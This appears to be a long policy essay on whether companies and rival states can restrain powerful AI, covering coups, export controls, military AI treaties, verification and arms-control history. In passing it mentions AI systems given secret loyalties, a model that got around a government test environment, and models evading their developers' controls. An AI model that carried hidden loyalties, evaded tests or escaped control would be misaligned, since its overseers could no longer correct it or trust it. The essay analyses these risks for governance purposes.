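- Someone who builds or trains AI systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would spread as the government and the military adopted them.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Strengthening democratic governments against authoritarian rivals wouldn't remove the danger, because a company executive might be better placed than a politician to use a secret loyalty or exclusive access.

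Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. A model that refused an illegal order would do what the troops in Moscow did. But the D.C. Circuit's reading of supply-chain law in the Anthropic case could let the Pentagon exclude a company for building such refusals into a model. In an authoritarian state, the ruler decides what a loyal system should refuse, so it is unclear who would back these safeguards.

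No one has carried out such a coup, and AI may do less to free rulers from relying on other people than this argument assumes. Rulers would still need people to build and maintain the systems, and would have to trust those people not to give themselves secret control. A dictator who dismissed half the army would depend heavily on a few engineers, each of whom would be more dangerous than a soldier, though there would be fewer people to watch.

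### Leverage from outside

Other countries can put pressure on an authoritarian state that its own citizens can't. Besides restricting chip exports, the United States put the surveillance companies Hikvision, SenseTime and Megvii on a trade blacklist in October 2019, citing the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. All three stayed in business, and the Chinese government kept using surveillance technology in Xinjiang. Such controls can leave a government with less hardware, but they aren't voluntary commitments, and the government may look for other sources. A commentary on smuggling, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), alleges that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips have reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

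Restrictions give a government a reason to keep a promise only if keeping it gets the restrictions lifted. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) wants the United States to use the threat of throttling trade this way, to get a deal in which both countries slow down. He thinks China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

This kind of leverage has worked on a smaller state. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, removed Chinese equipment from its systems as it sought American technology, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The Emirates needed chips that it couldn't make or easily buy elsewhere. But the US government, as outsiders usually do, put its own security first and used its leverage to keep technology away from China, not to protect people in the Emirates from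 surveillance.

Suppliers of AI models have less leverage than suppliers of chips. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. But Wang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to extract its models' outputs and train their own models on them. Beijing can also use Chinese companies' open-weight models, which no foreign supplier can withdraw.

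The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is the longest-running test of whether companies can jointly resist government demands. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. A few years earlier, Yahoo had given the Chinese authorities data that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. GNI's members promise to interpret demands for censorship or user data narrowly, to ask for them in writing and to challenge those that seem unlawful. Independent assessors visit the companies periodically, and a board that includes the outside groups judges whether each company is making a good-faith effort to keep its promises.

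This is better verification than most AI pledges have, but GNI can't compel governments, and even democratic ones can hide their demands from the assessors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in 2013 after leaks about American surveillance, because secrecy laws prevented companies from telling even fellow members what they had been doing.

GNI's members have sometimes accepted real losses. Google stopped censoring its Chinese search engine in 2010 and lost most of its business there, but the state was hardly worse off because Chinese search engines took Google's place. Google later worked on a new censored version, which it abandoned after staff protests. In Myanmar, the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor left rather than activate surveillance equipment for the junta that had seized power in 2021. The sale of its network left its customers less protected,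 because the records of millions of them went to a group that included a local company with reported links to the military.

GNI now also works on AI. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, its director, Pielemeier (2026), compared four recent open letters on AI and found that all four treated independent oversight as essential. Independent oversight is also the condition an authoritarian government is least likely to accept for itself.

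### What such governments fear

Authoritarian governments have strong reasons to avoid some AI disasters. In China, a system that escapes its developers' control also escapes the Communist Party's. Xi said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control", and Thorbecke argues that Chinese officials have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked, even if they publicly dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering. Chinese models already give them reason for concern. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute.

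This is consistent with the sceptical argument, which is only that promises hold while they suit the government. If both sides in a stag hunt fear the same accident, a promise can help them coordinate without a court to enforce it. But the fear doesn't extend to every use of AI. SCSP asks whose control Xi has in mind when he calls for human control. In an essay that September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, including fabricated videos of senior leaders that might set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information.

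The Chinese government can also bind companies faster than most democracies can. It finished its rules on generative AI less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. No Chinese company can stop a rule by funding an election campaign or suing the regulator. But before the 2023 rules took effect, the CAC dropped or softened parts of its draft that developers would have struggled to meet, such as a requirement that all generated content be accurate. The government also wants growth. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says the government insists on both development and security and hasn't yet decided how to balance them for open models. Once a model's weights are published, the government can't undo that, however quickly it acts.

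Verification would be harder still. China has not proposed embedding evaluators in its AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments, according to The Straits Times. Controlling the press also makes it harder for a government to learn of an accident. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. An engineer who notices that a model is evading its controls may fear similar treatment for reporting it.

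## Which limits will rival states accept from one another?

Rival governments have accepted limits on military AI mainly when the limits matched what they were already doing or when nobody could check compliance. In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither promised to slow down or to let the other inspect its data centres. Washington and Moscow once accepted much stricter limits on missiles, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out strict limits.

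### Promises about military AI

None of the main texts on military AI bans a type of weapon, and no government appears to have publicly cancelled or redesigned a system because of these texts.

| Text | Conduct it rules out | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Using military AI without legal review, testing or a way to switch it off | Launched it | Not endorsed |
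| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Nothing specific | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Leaving nuclear decisions to AI | Endorsed | Not endorsed |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Nothing specific | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Nothing yet | Agreed to more talks | Agreed to more talks |

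Most of the Political Declaration resembles rules the Pentagon had already set for itself. In August 2023, three months before other states endorsed the declaration, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones, and it continued the plan afterwards. The declaration may have done more for smaller militaries that had no process for reviewing AI and could now copy an ally's.

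It is unclear why China refused to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024. Under the text, states would keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and two months later Xi agreed to nearly the same thing with Biden. China may have disliked another part of the text, or it may have preferred to make the promise to Washington as an equal.

The Biden–Xi statement is the most concrete of these promises, but neither country gave up much by making it. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, and no leader has an obvious reason to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war. The statement also allows both countries to use AI to interpret radar and satellite warnings, so a president could still have only a few minutes to make a decision based on a machine's mistake. In 1983, Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov,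 correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

The two countries may since have gone further. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean that a soldier approves every strike or only that a soldier switched the system on that morning.

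### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority at first supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Two EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules.

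Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft text at UN talks weakened during the last night. Supporters of a treaty accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements instead of a "protocol". At about 2 a.m. the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the outcome. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while accepting that others might view it less favourably.

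The ordinary laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but the conference added nothing to them. Anthropic's ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare was stricter than anything states have promised one another. China said in earlier rounds of the talks that it favoured a ban, but its 2018 definition covered only weapons that could not be switched off, which few commanders would want.

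Militaries have a strong reason to keep this option open. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, and a drone that can choose its own target doesn't need the link. Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, a month before the conference.

In October 1995, members of the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and in the same month the US Army cancelled a portable laser that could have done so. Few armies had such weapons in service or thought they needed them, and the ban did not cover the lasers that militaries valued, such as rangefinders. Autonomous drones are already much more useful than blinding lasers were.

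Løvold concludes that states that want rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Campaigners did this with landmines, and more than 160 countries joined the resulting 1997 ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the ban in 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers could likewise lose members if one of those powers threatened them.

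### Why arms control is rare

Weapons are expensive, so rivals could usually both save money by agreeing to hold fewer of them. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom do so because each side needs enough monitoring to catch the other cheating. That monitoring can also reveal where a state keeps its forces, how they work and how weak they are, which could help the other side attack them.

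An invented example shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose a state gains 6 if it cheats undetected and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. Inspectors have a level of access, m, between 0 and 1, which is also their chance of catching a cheat. Cheating doesn't pay if

4m ≥ 6(1 − m),

so m has to be at least 0.6. An honest state saves 3 by arming less, but full access would cost it 4 in lost security. It will accept inspection as long as 4m ≤ 3, which allows m to be as high as 0.75. Any level of access from 0.6 to 0.75 therefore works. If full access would cost the state 6 instead of 4, it won't accept more than 0.5, and no agreement is possible even though both sides would like to spend less.

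Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These arms races together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, American intelligence used UN inspections to eavesdrop on the units that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States and Britain targeted those units, among others, when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. A government that has seen this happen has reason to refuse inspectors even if it isn't hiding a weapon.

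### A treaty without inspections and one with them

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no routine inspections. Laboratories and vaccine factories use much the same equipment as a weapons programme, so inspectors would have needed access to a lot of legitimate work. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments got firm evidence of the programme's scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

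The convention survived, perhaps because other countries saw little military value in germs that could infect their own troops. The United States had given up its own biological weapons before the convention existed. But in 2001 it rejected a plan to add inspections, arguing that they wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction and could visit declared sites at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile,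 but had no right to move freely around either plant. Watching the exits gave each side a good chance of detecting cheating while revealing fairly little about how the other made its missiles.

Both countries also had longer-range weapons that could hit many of the same targets, so complying left neither defenceless. But the right to inspect ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile. American intelligence had detected the missile without inspectors, but Russia kept it despite years of complaints. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, citing Russia's missile and China's many missiles of the same range, which China was free to build because it had never joined. A deal on AI between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same two ways, if one of them kept violating it after the other found out or if a third country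 caught up.

### What inspectors could count

Training a frontier model today is harder to hide than growing germs, and more like building missiles, because only a few companies can make the best chips. A site training on 100,000 chips needs 140 megawatts if each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. A rival can spot buildings and power lines on that scale from a satellite. Governments can also track chips from the factory, though smugglers have already shown that some will go missing.

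Chips are a less reliable measure of AI capability each year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer under a fixed cap could, after two years, reach a level of performance that would have required eight times the cap at the start. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and the better algorithm might exist only in a few people's heads.

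Running a model is also much easier to hide than training one. A thousand chips would draw about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and could run copies of a capable model or adapt it for military work. The same model can sort hospital records or choose targets. A software update may be enough to let a drone attack targets it could previously only suggest. After a strike, outsiders cannot tell whether a human approved it.

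Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest for technologies that are widespread in both the economy and the armed forces and whose military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. Inspectors then need a lot of access to verify compliance, which also exposes many unrelated secrets. AI fits that description better every year. By their criteria, limiting large training runs seems feasible, but limiting how an army uses a finished model does not.

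### Are the tools ready?

People who work on verification disagree about how much of it could start now. AI Frontiers recommends on-site inspectors, who would need only simple methods, such as examining hardware and records and questioning staff. They could do this at a declared data centre, but not at a site they didn't know about. Iran, for example, built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom and disclosed it in 2009, after Western intelligence agencies had found it.

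Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose rules that auditors could check by looking at how a company uses its chips, without judging whether a line of research was dangerous. For example, a company might have to use 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, leaving 5% for secret work on better models. They think Washington could impose limits on American companies with almost no preparation, and that similar rules are promising between countries, with some changes. But a company with a million chips could still use 50,000 for secret work, and a rival state would have to trust that the company had declared all its chips.

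Mauricio Baker and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once. But many of the devices don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to fool them.

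These estimates differ partly because inspectors are available now and the devices are not. But a human inspector inside a data centre may learn about its algorithms, its security and the location of the model weights. A device that reported only how many operations a chip had performed would reveal far less, so a government that fears spies might accept it sooner, though even that isn't certain. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed that exported chips should report their location, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door.

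Rivals could build and test verification devices together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) finds that verification is one of the more suitable subjects for joint research, because the work needn't make anyone's models more capable. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after the experiment helped them agree on how to check compliance.

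### Amodei's ladder

In his September essay, Amodei described three agreements that democracies might reach with authoritarian governments, from the easiest to the hardest. ABC News lists them as a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, tests before models are released, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. With each successive agreement, a state would gain more by cheating, and its rivals would find the cheating harder to detect.

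Amodei's example of a dangerous use is producing biological weapons or letting users do so. A government gains almost nothing by letting strangers make such weapons, and a rival can check a promise to prevent this by putting dangerous questions to the country's public models. If a model's weights are public, the rival can also test how easily someone could remove the safeguards. It can't check what a military laboratory does with a private model, just as rivals couldn't look inside Soviet laboratories. This agreement is feasible mainly because most governments don't want to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons, so a new agreement could usefully add a duty to make companies block such requests.

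Under the next agreement, countries would test models before release for risks in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, possibly through a global standards body. A country that skipped the tests would reach the market some weeks earlier. Its rivals would probably notice, because they could buy access to the released model, run the tests themselves and publish the results. Both sides also have expertise to offer. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the United States may lead in tests and safeguards, while China has four years' experience of registering and testing models without dramatically slowing its companies.

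If testing is required only before release, a government could keep its most dangerous model for its own hackers and never have to test it. Sharing tests is also risky, because a rival can learn from a detailed test of hacking ability which attacks a country knows about and which ones worry it. Governments would probably share general methods and keep the most revealing questions secret.

A speed limit is the only one of the three that would slow the race itself. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is true if both sides slow down. Suppose they agree to let AI capability, by some common measure, no more than double each year, and one side secretly quadruples its own each year. After six months the cheat's AI is 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, and after two years it is four times as capable. If AI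 can also speed up AI research, the gap may grow faster still, and the honest side may no longer be able to punish the cheat when it finds out. Fearon identified this problem in bargains between a rising state and a declining one.

If states agreed to limit the speed of AI development, rivals would struggle to detect cheating in time. A data centre's power use doesn't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next model, and a developer can keep its best model for internal use. Verifying the limit would therefore require auditors or devices inside data centres, similar to those Lifland and colleagues suggest, and a reliable count of chips. Governments would have to allow the most access at the sites where they have the most to hide.

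Amodei compares the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each country its deterrent. The comparison is encouraging in one way, since the superpowers signed such a treaty in 1972 despite trusting each other very little. They could do so because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. But the treaty limited launchers and not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. A cap on chips would similarly push AI developers towards better algorithms. The cap might still be worth having if it delayed progress, but negotiators shouldn't expect it to limit capability for long.

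### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have barely started on this ladder. Biden administration officials met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks but agreed on nothing specific. Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place that September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

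Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese one uses "AI". Shortly before, each side had treated the idea of restrictions as a trick by the other. Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, and Chinese state-backed media had accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

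The Center for American Progress had argued that AI safety needs time more than it needs chips or money, and that the September meeting was a chance to gain some, but the leaders did not take that chance. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent's plans for the next round, in November, were more practical. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which would be a modest version of Amodei's middle step.

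The incident channel could be useful if a model escaped and spread across borders, because each government might otherwise mistake it for an attack by the other. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't specify who will staff it or what will happen after an alert. A channel also works only if governments use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the US defence secretary. In 1986, the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster until a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. A runaway AI model might leave no such trace until it had done damage.

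Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. The two leaders didn't settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Chips complicate any future deal because the United States restricts their export to hold China back, and a joint limit would require China to let outsiders count the ones it has.

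The two sides may also see the talks differently. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials say such talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument to offer Americans who doubt the value of talking, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible. This is a small example of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

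### Wider forums

China is also trying to build an international body of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai. The proposal focused on sharing AI with developing countries and coordinating rules and standards. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. The proposed organisation could give poorer countries more say over AI than they have in talks between two powers. But it would do little to restrain China unless members could inspect Chinese data centres, which wasn't part of the proposal. Countries that depend on Chinese technology may not want to push for inspections.

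Britain plans to work through the G20, the group of major economies that it will chair in 2027. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, a "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, but it normally works by consensus and can't enforce what it agrees. Trump could accept a sentence about human control, since by Bessent's account he has already accepted one about military decisions. Independent checks would be a much bigger concession from any of the three countries. Weapons may also be an uncomfortable subject for Britain, because nine days before Burnham's announcement its diplomats had reportedly been resisting binding rules in Geneva.

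## Does political change have to come first?

Companies rewrite their own limits and rival states rarely accept strict ones, so some critics conclude that politics has to change before anyone can restrain the most powerful AI actors. Whether they are right depends on what kind of political change they mean. A new law is a much smaller change than a new governing coalition, and both are smaller than the end of a regime or a change in who owns or controls AI.

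| Political change | Limits that probably have to wait for it | Limits that don't |
|---|---|---|
| New law | Rules that cover every company and that no company can rewrite | A company's refusal to sell its model for certain uses |
| New governing coalition | Strict federal rules that President Trump opposes | State laws, and measures that a sitting government comes to want |
| New owners or controllers of AI | Limits on how much power a few companies can hold | Safety tests, security and incident reports |
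| New regime | Protection of citizens from an authoritarian government | Agreements against accidents that the government also fears |

Passing a new law doesn't always require new politicians. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a milder one a year later, with the same party in control. A strict federal law would be harder to pass. Democrats won Congress in November 2026, but Trump opposes such a law, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The next president takes office in January 2029.

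### The argument for politics first

The sceptics' case has four steps:

1. Those who hold power over AI gain from having no constraints.
2. A limit binds them only if someone else can enforce it.
3. The possible enforcers are under their influence, depend on them or are the same people.
4. Proposals for coordination therefore presuppose a kind of politics that doesn't exist yet.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes a similar case against the most detailed plan for a slowdown, *AI 2040*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't simply assume the political transformation the policy depends on. Even a sympathetic account, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing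 Plan A*, describes an America that "makes only good choices".

Holders of AI power usually gain from having no constraints, but not equally, and some would gain from a rule that also bound their rivals. Executives and governments also fear some accidents. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's September meeting, although neither government had changed hands.

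Some limits can hold without an outside enforcer. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions on military use although nobody could have forced it to, and it suffered serious consequences. But its refusal didn't bind the Pentagon, which went to other suppliers. A limit that has to cover everyone needs an enforcer, though rivals, insurers or chip suppliers could help enforce it.

The claim about captured enforcers is the weakest of the three as a general statement, because only some enforcers are captured. A federal judge ruled for Anthropic against the Trump administration, two states have passed AI safety laws over the objections of large companies, and the EU can fine American developers.

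A more serious worry is that evaluators may depend on the companies they evaluate. Karpf asks who will pay the evaluators that Amodei wants inside every frontier company. If they earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. But bank supervisors, whom the law requires banks to admit, also earn less than bankers, and many later work for banks. Their example suggests that legal authority can make up for some dependence, which is an argument for a new law but not for larger political change.

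The conclusion also treats politics as more fixed than it is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo is encouraged by how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering Anthropic to restrict a model. The reversal shows that a sitting government can change its policy within months, but it gave nobody outside the government any power to hold it to the new policy.

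Plan A offers China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman thinks are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can catch cheating, but they can't make a government accept terms it dislikes. This is Friedman's best point, and it would still apply after a change of government in Washington. If Friedman is right, political change could be necessary for such a deal but not sufficient.

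### Who should hold the power?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue for changing the balance of power. They say new technology benefits most people only when someone can force its owners to share the gains. During much of Britain's Industrial Revolution, factory owners grew rich while workers' pay hardly rose. In their account, conditions improved as workers gained unions and eventually the vote. For AI, they want stronger unions and civil society, antitrust action, and reform of tax rules that currently favour machines over workers.

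Economic historians disagree about how long British wages stagnated. The order of events also only partly supports the argument that political change has to come first. Parliament limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors in 1833, when hardly any factory workers could vote. Many supporters of factory laws were landowners who disliked manufacturers. Reformers used this division within the elite long before workers had much political power.

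The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, reaches a similar view of power in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The chapter *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how the current path of AI came to look inevitable and how the federal government reversed its stance on regulation. If officials believe nobody can change the path, they won't try, so the institute wants workers and communities to contest that path. The defeat of data centres in November's ballot measures suggests this can work. But a town that keeps out a data centre has little influence over what a model built elsewhere can do.

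Even a company that kept all its promises would leave the question of who had authorised it to decide for everyone else. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies six tests from political theory to six arrangements for governing AI. Voluntary commitments by frontier companies fail four of them, the worst result of the six:

- Legitimacy, because no democratic body authorised the commitments.
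- Accountability, because no outside body can demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Non-domination, because the people affected can't contest a company's decisions.
- Resilience, because nothing takes over if a company's internal safety governance breaks down.

Rost thinks more disclosure wouldn't solve this, because a company writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, leaving no outside overseer to use the information. This differs from regulatory capture, where a regulator exists but has come under the industry's influence.

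Rost made all the ratings alone and acknowledges the limits of six cases. The commitments govern the most capable systems and also have the weakest institutions behind them, so the sample can't show whether capability or weak institutions cause the failures. Rost's claim that no institution could compel a frontier company to withdraw a model is already out of date, because the Commerce Department effectively did so in June. That order made the models easier to correct but did little to make their governance more legitimate, since the government didn't explain its security concern.

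A defender of voluntary limits could reasonably argue that a company needs no democratic mandate to hold a model back out of caution. That argument doesn't cover releasing a model, which exposes other people to a risk they haven't accepted. A law could supply the missing authority, though not automatically. Rost rates the EU's AI Act as strained on legitimacy even though an elected parliament passed it, partly because standards bodies without a democratic mandate translate words like "fairness" into technical specifications.

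### Starting small, and fearing the state

Incrementalists think that waiting for a better balance of power wastes time that governments could use to learn. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes avoiding overregulation for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual domestic path in which companies would first assess risks before large training runs, then improve their security, and later report on how customers use their computing power and admit auditors to data centres. Pledges can be early steps on such a path, as they were in California.

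Incrementalists risk taking a small step that satisfies everyone, so that nobody takes the next one. A step is more useful if it produces something that makes the next one easier, such as trained inspectors or a tested measuring device. By that standard, the auditors hired under the White House accord will help much more if they publish methods that a regulator could adopt than if only boards see their work.

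Others fear a strong state more than strong companies. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* warns of a "regulatory ratchet", in which a sensible guardrail creates an apparatus that then expands. Its examples are finance after 2008, aviation after the September 11 attacks and the regulation of medicines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, several critics of Plan A went further, calling its system for tracking chips an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

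That description seems exaggerated. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, so inspectors could ignore people's laptops. The fear about the officials in charge is better founded. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for terms it had earlier accepted. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* describes a forecasting workshop whose participants thought that if the government led a project to build advanced AI, there was a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control it.

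These critics usually oppose AI regulation, but their argument also supports putting political change first, since it implies that a president needs firmer checks before getting more power over AI. Kokotajlo partly agrees, and would pair new federal powers with oversight by the Supreme Court or a congressional committee. The danger would remain without a new law, because the administration used existing powers in June and against Anthropic. A statute with published criteria might give officials less discretion than they have now.

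### How the makers of CFCs accepted a ban

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the best example of a powerful industry accepting binding limits without a political transformation first. It protects the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light, against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators.

Scientists first suggested in 1974 that CFCs might destroy ozone. The American company DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Meanwhile, it asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science, and warned of the cost to an industry that employed more than 200,000 Americans.

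Companies that bought CFCs acted before the government did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its spray cans, other large companies followed, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. American producers lost an estimated 20% of the global market because European companies kept selling them. Scientists then lowered their estimates of the damage, the Reagan administration had little sympathy for more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes. DuPont had identified some, but customers wouldn't pay more for them while cheap CFCs were available.

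In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year, DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. One of them and the head of the industry's lobby group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted. CFCs had also become barely profitable, whereas DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by restricting the cheaper CFCs. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

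In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Members also agreed to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which reduced the advantage of not joining. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

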